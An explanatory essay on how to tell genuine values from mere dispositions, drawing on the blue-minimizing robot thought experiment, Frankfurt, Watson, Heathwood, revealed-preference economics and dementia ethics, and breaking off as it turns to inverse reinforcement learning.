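# How to tell which of our motives are genuine values and which are only dispositions

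## The question and the terms it needs

People feel and act on many motives. They get bored, sympathise with strangers, love their families, mind losing £20 more than they enjoy finding it, and leave the room to get away from certain smells. Some of these motives are probably values, in the sense that the person would still be guided by them after thinking about them for a very long time. Others may be only dispositions, or habits of the nervous system. The standard example is a smoker who lights up while wishing the craving would go away.

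Telling values from habits is a problem in ethics and the theory of value, and it draws heavily on psychology and decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty). Someone who counts every urge as a value will end up organising their life around cravings. But rejecting every motive that is hard to justify may mean giving up friendship as well as smoking.

### The robot that shoots blue things

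Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, approaches the problem by describing a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot follows a short program. It rolls forward a set distance, sweeps the camera, and averages the colour values in the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the world the blue patch corresponds to, and rolls on.

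Anyone who watched the machine for an afternoon would say that it wants less blue in the world. A hospital might use it to burn out cancer cells marked with blue dye, or the Department of Homeland Security might have built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. In either case, the description is brief and, in ordinary surroundings, completely accurate.

Suppose the robot is in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object into the air five metres ahead. A machine that wanted less blue would destroy the projector. This robot sweeps its camera across the projector, registers nothing above the threshold, reaches the hologram, and fires its laser through empty air. If it is sent in again, it does the same thing.

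Alexander's other test is a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things reach the camera as blue. If the robot wants less blue, it should resist anyone who tries to fit the lens, since the lens will ruin its work. If the lens goes on anyway, it should compensate by shooting at whatever now looks yellow. The robot does neither. It might shoot the person fitting the lens, but only if that person is wearing blue. Once the lens is on, it still shoots at whatever looks blue, so it burns yellow objects.

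An observer could keep the description by adding qualifications, saying that the robot wants less of whatever its present visual system represents as blue, except where holograms are concerned. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms to a formula until it matches the existing data, without making it any better at predicting the next case. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had a goal, it was the department that commissioned the robot, and that goal was lost when the programmers turned it into code.

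Alexander also gives the robot human-level intelligence, in a side module that cannot read the robot's program and learns about itself only by watching what the robot does. The module concludes, as the onlooker did, that it is on a mission against blue. Even if it learns exactly how holograms work, the laser still fires at the hologram. After the lens goes on, the module knows that it is shooting yellow things, feels ashamed, and wonders why it can't summon the will to attack blue ones. It then consults a series of advisers. One tells it that robots only pretend to care about blue to impress allies, another that two agents with opposite tastes in colour live inside it, and another that it needs techniques for staying focused. Alexander grants that each of them understands part of the puzzle, but he thinks the mistake was made earlier, when somebody first called it a blue-minimising robot.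 A person who reasons "I keep doing this, so I must value it" is in roughly the module's position.

A commenter under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* suggested how people might differ from this robot. The robot doesn't care what it "actually wants", but humans do, because they have extra machinery that lets them consider the question. In an unfamiliar situation, a person can at least say that they aren't sure and would defer to a wiser version of themselves. Another commenter replied by imagining a robot that gives this kind of thoughtful, self-critical answer when asked, then goes back to zapping blue. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since talking about one's values doesn't amount to having them if nothing one says can ever change what one does. In people, saying and doing are loosely connected, and some smokers who say they want to quit do so.

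Wei Dai added the example of a robot that plans. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and gives a negative score to every blue cell that remains. It behaves just like Alexander's machine, but unlike that machine, it has a goal. The goal concerns a grid of intrinsically coloured cells, which doesn't exist, so it's unclear what would count as achieving it. Someone who has spent years trying to please a god they no longer believe in may have a similar problem.

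### Many motives, but how many values?

Alexander, writing as Yvain, developed the idea in fifteen more posts of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)*, which range from reinforcement in animals to self-deception and the limits of introspection. On 27 July 2011, Dai considered what the series implies if a person's actual values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, the state in which their judgements about cases fit their general principles. Most of our complicated apparent values, meaning the motives that look like values before they are tested, could then easily be mere behaviour that we would discard after enough reflection.

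Dai was responding to an argument from evolution. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, asks why people aren't obsessed with inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of one's genes that reach the next generation, including copies carried by relatives. An organism that cared only about this is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving organisms don't reproduce, and investigate odd things because it knew that doing so tends to help it reproduce. It would have no reason to use contraception.

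According to Yudkowsky, natural selection never produced humans like that, because it modifies existing designs and cannot rebuild a brain from scratch. Reward guided behaviour long before any animal could think far ahead. Eating sweet food in autumn leads to stored fat, which leads to surviving the winter, mating in spring and having offspring in summer, but no animal had to work that out, because the food tasted good. The rewards that spread came soon after the behaviour and correlated with reproduction only through its later effects. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of the rewards they already had. They did not plan for genetic fitness, a concept nobody would have until the twentieth century.

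So people ended up with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". They love sugar and fat, their children, status, sex, dancing, play and learning, and they pursue these things even when this no longer helps them reproduce, as when they eat chocolate, use birth control or listen to Bach on a CD.

From this history he and others on the site argued for what they call the complexity of value, the thesis that no single rule or handful of rules generates everything people care about. More exactly, they claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program prints it, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce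 it. Defenders of the thesis often cite the philosopher William Frankena's open-ended list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation.

Even if the whole evolutionary history is correct, it explains only why people have many separate motives. To conclude that they have many separate values, we must also assume that a large share of those motives would survive reflection, which the history doesn't show. Dai's examples are the random swearing of a person with Tourette's syndrome and the precise ease with which some people get hooked on gambling. Either would take a lot of space to describe fully, but neither belongs in a description of what anybody values. The evolutionary argument can't distinguish these cases from love of one's children, which is also a product of selection.

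Near the end of *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky approves of the shards. He writes that it is well that evolution's one goal splintered, though he admits that it takes a human to think so, and he asks what people would otherwise do with the future. His approval is better evidence for complex values than the evolutionary story is, because he has looked at the motives and decided to keep them, but it is evidence about only one person.

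A reader pressed Dai on particulars. Given time to reflect, would he really discard boredom, or sympathy for other conscious humans? He thought he might. He plainly had boredom as an emotion and as a behaviour, but he saw no clear reason to make it into a preference, and there were times when he wished he didn't get bored so easily. The reader was willing to bet that most people who profess to like simple values would refuse to part with these things when it came to it. (Whether a motive needs a reason to stay or a reason to go is a dispute in its own right.)

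Dai argues that the case for human values being complex is inconclusive, without claiming that they are simple. He also suggests that someone with a strong intuition in favour of simple values could be right about their own. This suggestion is the contentious one, since it allows two people with the same evolved motives to have quite different values without either being mistaken.

Another commenter doubted that discarding motives would make a person's values much simpler. Suppose reflection leaves someone with a single concern, that there be as much pleasure as possible. They still have to decide what counts as a pleasure, whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether to add pleasures up or average them, and what to do if the universe is infinite. The reply was that this shows every value system to be complicated, but doesn't show that human values are much more complicated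 than a pleasure-maximiser's. That seems fair, because even a single concern may take many pages to spell out, and Yudkowsky's argument was supposed to establish that there are many concerns.

### The working vocabulary

Much of the disagreement above comes from people using "want", "goal" and "value" for different things, so a few words need fixed meanings.

A motive is anything a person feels or acts on that pushes them towards or away from something, whether or not it is a value. Wanting a second slice of cake is a motive, and so is being reluctant to ring a friend after a quarrel. A motive counts as a genuine value here when it meets whatever standard is under discussion. Dai's standard was endorsement in reflective equilibrium, but there are others, and they don't always pick out the same motives.

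A disposition is a tendency to act or feel in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not the person is aiming at anything. During a power cut, people walk into a dark room and flick the light switch even though they know the power is off, and they do it again in the next room. The robot's firing at the hologram is the same kind of behaviour, and so is everything else it does.

A preference is a ranking of one state of affairs above another that guides choice across different situations. A father who wants his daughter home safe will phone her, and if the phone is dead he'll ring her friends or drive out to look for her. These actions have little in common except their aim. A forged message saying she is already home might stop him looking, but it wouldn't give him what he wanted, and he would say so if he found out. The robot doesn't rank states of the world in this way. At most,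 we could say it ranks "blue on camera and laser fired" above "blue on camera and laser idle".

Reflection is thinking over one's motives, using better information and comparing cases, to decide which to keep. For example, a woman who resents her sister's promotion may notice that a friend's promotion, to a better job, didn't bother her. The comparison doesn't settle whether she should keep the resentment, but it gives her reason to question it, and she may decide she'd rather be without it.

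A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the option with the highest expected number is the one the person prefers. A commuter might give a dry bicycle ride 10, the train 6 and a soaking 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, cycling has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she cycles. At 50 per cent, the expected value of cycling falls to 5, so she takes the train. She switches at 40 per cent, where both options are worth 6.

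The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, such as never ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, then some utility function describes those choices by assigning a number to each outcome. We can tell from these numbers what the person prefers and how strongly, but not whether any of those preferences is a genuine value.

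Real people break the conditions fairly often. A commenter under *To what degree do we have goals*, a later post in Alexander's series, argued that this doesn't show they have no goals. If goals are only a convenient fiction, then beliefs seem equally doubtful, and anyone who tried to learn the truth about the robot was deluded in thinking they were trying. The commenter suggested that if humans fail some criterion for having goals, we can easily drop the criterion. This is a sensible defence of goals in general, but it doesn't help someone who is wondering about one particular motive.

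### The order of work

That person needs a standard first, because "is my boredom a value?" has no answer until somebody says what would make it one. They can then test the motive against the standard by looking at what they do, what they say on reflection and where the motive came from. Some motives will still be in doubt, so it helps to decide beforehand whether doubt counts for or against a motive. Anyone who decides afterwards will be tempted to pick whichever rule saves their favourites. A surviving motive is worth writing down as a preference only after these steps, and a usable version has to specify how much of one thing the person would give up for how much of another. Finally, they should go back to their original list of motives and look for any that have gone missing without a decision to drop them.

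## Choosing what makes a motive a value

A woman who is dieting to lose weight passes an open tin of biscuits at work and feels an urge to take one. She has eaten breakfast, and she knows she'd be annoyed with herself by lunchtime if she took it. Whether the urge is one of her values depends on what makes a motive a value. Philosophers have defended at least four answers, and the urge counts as a value on some but not on others. Most of these philosophers were writing about other topics, such as free will or well-being, so their accounts need a little adapting before we can use them to sort motives.

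### Being disposed to bring something about

On the broadest standard, every desire is a value, and a desire is any disposition to bring something about. The philosopher Michael Smith defended this account of desire in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). He distinguishes beliefs from desires by what happens when they don't fit the facts. If a woman believes the chemist's is open and also wants it to be, she drops the belief when she sees the shutters down, but she still wants it to be open and may bang on the shutters. Smith therefore takes a desire that p to be a state that tends to persist when the person perceives that not-p, and that disposes them to make p true.

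Smith deliberately leaves feelings out of the definition. A father can spend thirty years wanting his children to do well and feel nothing about it most of the time. People also have desires they would sincerely deny. Smith imagines a man who goes out of his way each morning to buy his newspaper at a stand where mirrors behind the counter let him look at himself. He would deny that this was why he went, but if the owner took the mirrors down, he'd start buying his paper somewhere else.

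Smith thinks that valuing something is closer to believing one would want it if one were fully rational. He never claimed that all desires are values, though that claim is tempting because it gives an observer something to measure.

Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) has the best-known case against it. A man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. He isn't after music or news, he doesn't mind silence, and he sees nothing good in a radio's being on. We can make him as resourceful as we like, hunting for batteries and extension leads, so that, unlike the blue-minimising robot, he steers towards the same outcome in different situations. His disposition then fits Smith's definition very well. Yet it's hard to believe that it gives him any reason to turn on a radio, or that a kind friend should buy him more radios.

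Some real people resemble the radio man. In the comments on Alexander's *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), a post about people who act against their own better judgement, readers argued over whether compulsions are preferences. By their account, the economist Bryan Caplan thought that obsessive hand-washers simply prefer to wash, since they would stop if someone held a gun to their head. One reader answered that a person with a broken foot would also climb the stairs at gunpoint. Another tried to improve the theory by suggesting that hand-washers want million-to-one certainty that their hands are clean, while most people settle for a hundred to one. But someone who has to lock a door exactly nine times may be distressed by locking it eleven times, and the extra turns shouldn't make anyone less certain that it is locked. A reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder described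 having to touch a red dish on every trip out of the back door, with a nagging fear that their mother would otherwise die, while knowing that the dish had nothing to do with it.

Defenders of the dispositional account can say that Quinn's case only seems odd because he describes so little of the man. If silent radios frustrated him and he was pleased when one came on, we would readily say that he had a strange desire. That's probably true, but we would then be attributing the desire because of his frustration and pleasure, not just his disposition. Defenders can instead agree that the radio man has a desire but deny that desires alone make anything worth doing. This keeps Smith's theory of desire but gives up the standard of value.

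By this standard, the dieter's urge is a value because it moves her hand towards the tin. Her aim of losing weight is also a value, and whichever guides her actions more often presumably matters more to her. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes a test that casts doubt on this way of ranking values. Three-year-olds see one tray with five treats and one with two, and they receive the tray they *don't* point at. Although they understand the rule, many point at the five and end up with two, so an observer who went by their choices alone would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

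### Being attracted to it

Chris Heathwood, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), distinguishes two senses of "want". A man who drives to the dentist wants to go in the behavioural sense, since he is disposed to get himself there. He may not want to go in the second sense, which requires genuine attraction to the thing wanted. Heathwood argues that only desires of this second kind bear on how well someone's life goes. If we use this as a standard for values, the radio man's disposition fails because he finds nothing appealing about radios.

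Some neuroscience supports distinguishing motivation from feeling. Sotala cites Kent Berridge's finding that "wanting" a food, which is like craving, and "liking" it, which is like finding it tasty, depend on different processes in the brain. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala suspects that the values people care most about involve liking, and that wanting without liking is closer to a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Berridge's liking differs somewhat from Heathwood's attraction, because liking concerns an experience as it happens and attraction is to a prospect. Someone could be thrilled by the thought of a cruise, for example, and then hate being on it.

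On this view, if the dieter pictures the chocolate biscuit and her mood lifts, she is attracted to it, and her urge to eat it counts as a value despite her diet. If she is eating her fourth biscuit while reading emails and barely tasting it, she has only a disposition to eat it.

Depression is the difficult case. A severely depressed nurse may go to work and look after her patients well even though nothing about the work or its results appeals to her. It would be strange to tell her that she has stopped valuing her patients' recovery. A defender can answer that it would attract her if she were well, but this answer relies on a disposition again, and the defender would have to explain why this disposition counts when the radio man's doesn't.

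Part of the trouble may be that "desire" covers several things. The philosophy paper *Desire's Own Reasons* treats a typical desire as a cluster of motivation, good feeling about the prospect, a tendency for the thing to occupy one's attention, and possibly an evaluation. The nurse has the motivation and the attention but lacks the feeling. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers goes further, arguing that desires involving feeling are quite distinct from goals and that philosophers often confuse the two. If he is right, Heathwood's standard would tell us which desires are values but leave out a person's goals, which seem at least as good candidates for values.

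This account may also count too many motives as values. A man could feel a rush of pleasure at the thought of hurting people, wish he didn't, and never hurt anyone. He would be attracted to cruelty in Heathwood's sense, but most of us would hesitate to call cruelty one of his values.

### Wanting to be moved by it

That man's own attitude to his motive seems to matter. Harry Frankfurt made such attitudes central in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), where he compares three drug addicts with the same physical craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to be the one that moves him. The willing addict is pleased to be an addict, and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

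A second-order volition, in Frankfurt's terms, is wanting a particular desire to move one to act. Wanting to have the desire isn't enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand her patients, and still want never to take it. Frankfurt was explaining what it is to be a person with free will. If his account is used as a standard for values, the craving counts as a value for a willing addict but not for an unwilling one, even if both take the same doses at the same times.

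It also lets the dieter's answer change with the occasion. At work she wants to walk past the tin, so the urge isn't one of her values. At her grandmother's on Sunday she may want to enjoy the biscuits with everyone else and be glad of her appetite.

The usual objection is a regress. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so why should it have authority over the first? If it has authority because the person wants to be moved by it, we need a third-order desire, and so on. In 1971 Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) compares this to checking a sum. Someone could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once they're confident that more checking would give the same result. This seems a good account of when to stop. It's less clear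 that it explains why the second-order desire had authority, because a sum has a right answer and Frankfurt doesn't say that there is one for desires.

A person can also pick up second-order desires from the people around them. *Wanting to Want*, a post on LessWrong, compares a heroin addict who wants to stop wanting heroin with a closeted gay man who wishes he weren't attracted to men. Their desires have the same structure, but few readers will think the gay man's attraction is alien to him in the way the craving is alien to the addict. Experimental philosophers have also reversed the heroin case, describing a woman who has a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends, who all use the drug. Anyone who sides with the addict's second-order desire but against this woman's is probably relying on their own opinion of heroin.

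In a post also called *Wanting To Want*, on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson explains such cases in general by suggesting that we want what is useful to us but want to want whatever makes us look good to others. Frankfurt could reply that his account concerns which desires are a person's own, and that these need not be wise or admirable. The reply is consistent, but it means that other people can take away one of a man's values by making him ashamed of it.

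### Judging it good

Gary Watson, who pressed the regress objection in *Free Agency* (1975), proposed that a motive gets its authority from the person's judgement about what is worth doing. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in doing it, so their urges have no authority, not even as weak values outweighed by stronger ones.

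Watson also thought this fitted how people deliberate. Someone deciding whether to leave a job usually asks whether leaving would be a good idea, and rarely asks which of their desires they want to be moved by. A judgement that leaving is good isn't a desire about a desire, so the regress doesn't start.

The dieter may well think the pleasure of a biscuit is a small good. By Watson's standard, her urge then reflects a value, though one she thinks her health outweighs. By Frankfurt's standard, it isn't a value if she doesn't want to be moved by it. This difference matters if she is wondering whether to give up biscuits for good, since by Watson's standard she would be losing something. But if she thinks the biscuits are stale and not even nice, her urge is like the squash player's.

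Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is an awkward case for Watson. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, which he has grown up believing is theft and therefore wrong. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds himself lying to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has behaved badly. If Huck's values can include only what he judges good, his loyalty to Jim is a weakness and his respect for slaveholders' property is a value. We could reply that Huck does judge Jim's friendship to be good but lacks the words to say so. That may be true, but the more we infer judgements from what people can't help doing, the harder it is to tell Watson's standard from the others.

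The opposite case, in which someone judges a thing good but doesn't value it, is easier to find. Many people judge that opera is a fine thing but don't care if they never hear another one. Watson accepted in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that his earlier paper had treated valuing something and judging it good as the same thing, and that someone can fail to value what they judge to be valuable.

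### Conscious and unconscious motives

Frankfurt, Watson and Alexander all side with the part of a person that can step back and comment. Alexander gives his reasons in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, where he responds to the suggestion that people who complain of akrasia (acting against their own better judgement) are only covering for what they really prefer. Caplan's example was a drunk who loses his wife and children. People pity the man if he says he was a fool, but are horrified if he says he likes whiskey better than his family. He can keep drinking either way, so we should expect him to claim regret whether or not he feels any.

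Alexander calls this the Cynic's Theory. The Naive Theory is that the drunk really wants to stop and that something unconscious hijacks his actions. Alexander first objects that the regret doesn't look like a performance. He had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters don't usually eat cupcakes as soon as they're alone. The Cynic can answer that people deceive others best when they have deceived themselves, so the regret is sincere and still serves to impress. But Alexander argues that the two theories then agree that the man's conscious mind determines what he says and his unconscious mind determines what he does. They differ only over which mind's preference is called his real one.

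If he's right, more facts about the drunk won't settle the question, and we have to choose. Alexander chooses the conscious mind because it can reason, take account of morality and have experiences. In the discussion afterwards, he imagined a laptop that detects attractive women nearby and displays an instruction to mate with them. Nobody would feel obliged to obey it, and he saw no reason to respect the same program more because it ran inside his skull. He also wrote that although he feels his lust, the lust itself has no feelings.

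Hanson is less impressed by the conscious mind, which he compares in *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* to a company's public relations department. The department writes high-minded accounts of decisions the company made for profit. It has some influence, since it can warn the boss that a plan will look terrible, but it doesn't run the firm. When people notice that low motives explain their behaviour better than high ones, they can start living up to their ideals or admit that they care about them less than they thought. Hanson recommends admitting it, and suspects that most people who try harder to live up to their ideals only add another layer of self-deception. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that even if his actions have causes he doesn't know about, his ideals are still the ones he chose, and he now has to enforce them.

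Hanson said he had argued for a compromise between the conflicting parts of a person, although readers sometimes took him to be saying that the unconscious is right. He reported that when he proposed this compromise to several people at a meetup, all of them preferred a vigilant internal war. In *Beware Commitment* he describes the mind as a delicate balance between idealistic thinking about distant matters and practical thinking about close ones, and he warns against crude attempts to make one side win big. He held that, in general, every side can expect to get more of what it wants from a deal than from all-out conflict. Caplan (Econlib, 2009) asked why anyone should believe this of *every* side, since some parties may be better at fighting than at bargaining, and it takes only one willing side to have a conflict.

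A compromise over biscuits might be to eat one every Friday. Alexander replied, two years after his first post, that such a bargain can't work because an urge responds to rewards and not to promises. The promise of a biscuit on Friday won't weaken the urge on Thursday. He did allow that total suppression can backfire, just as putting out every small forest fire lets fuel build up for a huge one. A weekly biscuit may therefore be a sensible way to manage the urge, but he wouldn't say that she owes it to the urge.

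One commenter came close to reconciling the two sides. He agreed that the unconscious is not a second person, and compared it to a big dumb array of thermostats. But he thought people had set most of the thermostats themselves, for purposes they once considered good, and that an urge often won't go away until they work out what its purpose was. If the dieter learned as a child that biscuits with her father were the only quiet part of the day, she might want to keep some quiet time but give up the biscuits. Alexander was happy with this because it gives people a reason to pay attention to an urge without giving the urge itself any weight in their decisions.

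Dai tested the options on an imaginary agent in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009). The agent's unconscious part wants health, sex, status and power. It can't act directly, so it steers a conscious part with pleasure and pain, and sometimes changes what the conscious part values. A mathematician like this might decide that number theory is a waste of time and go into politics, unaware that the change serves his status. If we treat the agent as a whole, the unconscious aims look like the real values and the love of mathematics looks like a means to them. If we consider only the conscious part, the agent's values depend on when we ask. Dai listed Hanson's compromise as a third possibility but said he didn't understand the rationale for it.

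This is a toy model. A reader pointed out that number theory is a poor route to status or sex, so such passions are more likely to be misfirings of some general mechanism than clever plans. But Dai's worry about instability doesn't depend on there being such plans. The dieter's conscious aims may also shift, from losing weight in January to enjoying life in August, and siding with the conscious mind doesn't tell her which of those aims to accept.

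Another commenter objected to Alexander's choice on different grounds, arguing that our conscious ethics is only an imperfect model of moral reactions that we produce unconsciously. Philosophers propose a principle, such as adding up everyone's happiness, and then somebody points out that it favours an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one with wonderful lives. Most people recoil at this, and the philosophers revise the principle. If we revise our theories because of such reactions, it's odd to say that only the theories express what we value.

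This is a good objection to ignoring unconscious reactions. It doesn't show that they always override our principles, and the commenter granted that people sometimes keep the principle and dismiss the reaction. He also didn't think "conscious" and "unconscious" marked the right boundary, since every conscious thought depends on unconscious work. Alexander agreed that it would be better to speak of endorsed and disowned motives, or, in psychiatric terms, ego-syntonic and ego-dystonic ones.

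Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might produce motivation, offered an explanation in 2025 for why endorsed motives feel so much like the true self. He thinks that people have an innate drive, which he calls approval reward, that makes it pleasant to do what someone they admire would approve of, even when that person isn't there. The drive also affects how pleasant people find thoughts about their own desires. For the dieter, "I'm someone who looks after her health" is a pleasant thought and "I'm someone who can't leave the biscuits alone" is not, so she sees the desire for health as her own and the desire for biscuits as foreign to her. Byrnes thinks this effect is strong but not decisive, and a tired person may well decide to ignore what their best self would do.

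If Byrnes's hypothesis is right, the sense of ownership is a poor guide to what is morally good. A bully who beats someone up in front of admiring friends may take real pride in it. The closeted man's shame would have the same source, so the hypothesis offers a possible mechanism for what Hanson suspects about wanting to want. Endorsed motives may still be values, but "it feels like the real me" would be a much weaker argument that they are.

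### Treating feelings as evidence

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell propose that we hold beliefs about our values and revise them as we revise other beliefs, with pleasant and unpleasant feelings as the evidence. They therefore avoid choosing between feelings and endorsement. They start from remarks like "I thought I wanted X, but I tried it and it was pretty meh". Someone who says this treats their values as something they can be wrong about.

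Their example is a diner trying escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. The diner enjoys them and concludes that they are good. On learning that they are ant larvae, the diner feels disgust and lowers the estimate of how good they are. The diner then learns that escamoles are healthy and raises the estimate a little, without any new feeling, because the diner already believes that health is valuable. Finally, the diner reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. That aversion would have produced the disgust anyway, so the disgust is weaker evidence about the diner's values than it seemed, and the diner raises the estimate again.

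Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose the diner initially gives a probability of one half to each of two independent claims, "eating larvae is against my values" and "I have a built-in aversion to insects". Either would cause disgust, and nothing else would. The chance of disgust is then three quarters, so feeling it raises the probability that eating larvae is against the diner's values to 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two thirds. If the diner then becomes certain of the built-in aversion, the probability drops back to one half rather than to zero, because finding another cause for a feeling only cancels the feeling as evidence.

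The dieter can reason the same way. She would crave sugar at eleven in the morning whether or not biscuits mattered to her, so the craving is very weak evidence that they do. She might learn more from how much she enjoys a biscuit when she isn't hungry, or from whether she misses them after a month without.

A reader asked how anyone knows that a built-in reaction isn't itself a value. Wentworth answered that he didn't yet understand when people treat their reactions as coming from something other than their values. This is a large gap, because the diner's reasoning began by assuming that the aversion to insects wasn't a value. Another reader pointed out that an illness that makes singing feel meaningless could be hiding the singer's love of singing, or could show that they love singing only when well. Both explanations fit every feeling the singer will ever have. Wentworth compared values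 to an apple shown on a television screen, with no real apple behind it. Viewers can still learn about the apple, and if half the screen turns blue, they'll blame the set rather than the apple. He accepted that two people with much the same feelings could reach different conclusions about their values, with no evidence that would settle the disagreement.

Others doubted that there is anything to discover. If a teenager's highest ideal embarrasses her at thirty, she may have been wrong about her values, or she may have changed. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal describes how people think about their values, but leaves open whether those thoughts refer to anything real.

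### Valuing without being able to reflect

The writers discussed so far assume that people can look back over their feelings and draw conclusions. Many people with dementia can't do this for long. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher of law Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She opened her mystery novels at random pages, painted much the same picture every day and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches.

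Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which rest on convictions about what makes a life good as a whole. He thinks Margo still has experiential interests but can no longer form critical ones, because she has lost her sense of her life as a whole. Her critical interests are the ones she had before the illness. Suppose she had signed a document before she fell ill, refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented. Dworkin concludes that respect for her autonomy would require doctors to follow it, even though she is now happy.

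Agnieszka Jaworska disagreed in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She accepts that many patients lose the sense of their life as a whole, but argues that they can still value things without it. One of her examples is Dr B, an Alzheimer's patient who took part in a psychologist's research. He regarded the project as serious scientific work, took pride in helping with it, and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. For Jaworska, a person values something, rather than merely desiring it, if they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it and their self-respect depends partly on living up to it. This is close to asking whether they would press a button that removed the motive. Dr B seems to meet these conditions, regardless of what he had forgotten about his career.

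Dworkin's defenders can answer that Dr B has only fragments of his old values, and can't say how much the project should weigh against anything else in his life. But even healthy people seldom consider their whole lives before deciding what matters. Jaworska adds that a patient who can't work out how to act on a value may need someone else's help to do so, but that this is no reason to disregard the value. Her argument is persuasive for people like Dr B, but it doesn't cover patients in the last stages of the disease, who may have no view about what would be a mistake.

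Suppose the dieter is now eighty, has moderate Alzheimer's, and asks for a biscuit every afternoon with no memory of having dieted. Her request expresses a value by the dispositional standard, and by Heathwood's too if her face lights up at the tin. Frankfurt would have to call her a wanton if she no longer cares which of her desires moves her. Dworkin would call her wish for the biscuit an experiential interest, and a good reason to give it to her unless doing so conflicts with something she cared about more deeply before her illness. Jaworska would probably call it a mere desire as well. But if she won't take a biscuit until each of her visitors has one, and is ashamed when she forgets to offer, hospitality is still one of her values on Jaworska's account.

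## Reading values from behaviour, and what behaviour leaves open

If every disposition is a value, we can see directly what the dieter values by watching her at the biscuit tin. On the other standards, her behaviour is only evidence, because she might reach for the tin out of a desire she endorses or one she wishes she didn't have. Other people can still check behaviour more easily than any other evidence, and economists have built a theory of preference on it.

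### What a choice reveals

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to describe shoppers without guessing at what they were thinking. If a woman buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another instead, she has revealed a preference for the one she bought. He asked only that she be consistent, so she shouldn't buy the second basket on another day when she can still afford the first.

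Suppose apples cost £1, packets of biscuits cost £2, and a woman with £10 buys four apples and three packets. She could have had six apples and two packets for the same money, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more biscuits. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £14 on six apples and two packets, although her old basket would have cost only £11. No fixed ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases. A shopper whose choices never conflict like this, either directly or through a chain of other baskets, behaves as if she were maximising a utility function.

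Amartya Sen objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that economists use a single preference ranking to describe what a person chooses, and then treat it as a record of her interests, her welfare and her opinion about what she ought to do. Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes a man miserable and he gives £20 to stop it, he acts from sympathy. If he feels no worse but gives £20 because he thinks torture is wrong, he acts from commitment. The donation is the same in both cases. But a pill that made him forget about the torture would solve his problem in the first case, while in the second he would think it irrelevant because the torture would continue.

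Sen later described a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would have taken one if there had been two. Judging only by her choices, she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing, though her taste for apples hasn't changed. Economists can restore consistency by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different options. That seems reasonable, but it requires an observer to know already that she cares about manners, which is the kind of thing the observer was supposed to learn from her choices.

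Even a single choice with no audience can be hard to interpret. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. They may prefer Lisbon, or be indifferent and have picked at random, or find that the two cities are good in ways they can't compare. Suppose we offer them £20 to choose Barcelona. An indifferent traveller should now take Barcelona, while one who can't compare the cities may still be unable to rank them. But that traveller still has to pick one, and an observer who sees only the booking won't know how they decided.

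People's choices may also reflect ignorance. A man who buys the cheaper insurance may want less cover, or he may not have read forty pages of exclusions. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) examines how far economists can recover what people would choose if working through such information took no effort, and finds that this is possible in some applications but not in others.

### The man who always takes the biscuit

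In all of these examples the person has some sensible reason for acting, but we don't know which. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong proved that the difficulty extends well beyond such cases. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for having a computer infer what someone wants from what they do, but their argument also applies to human observers.

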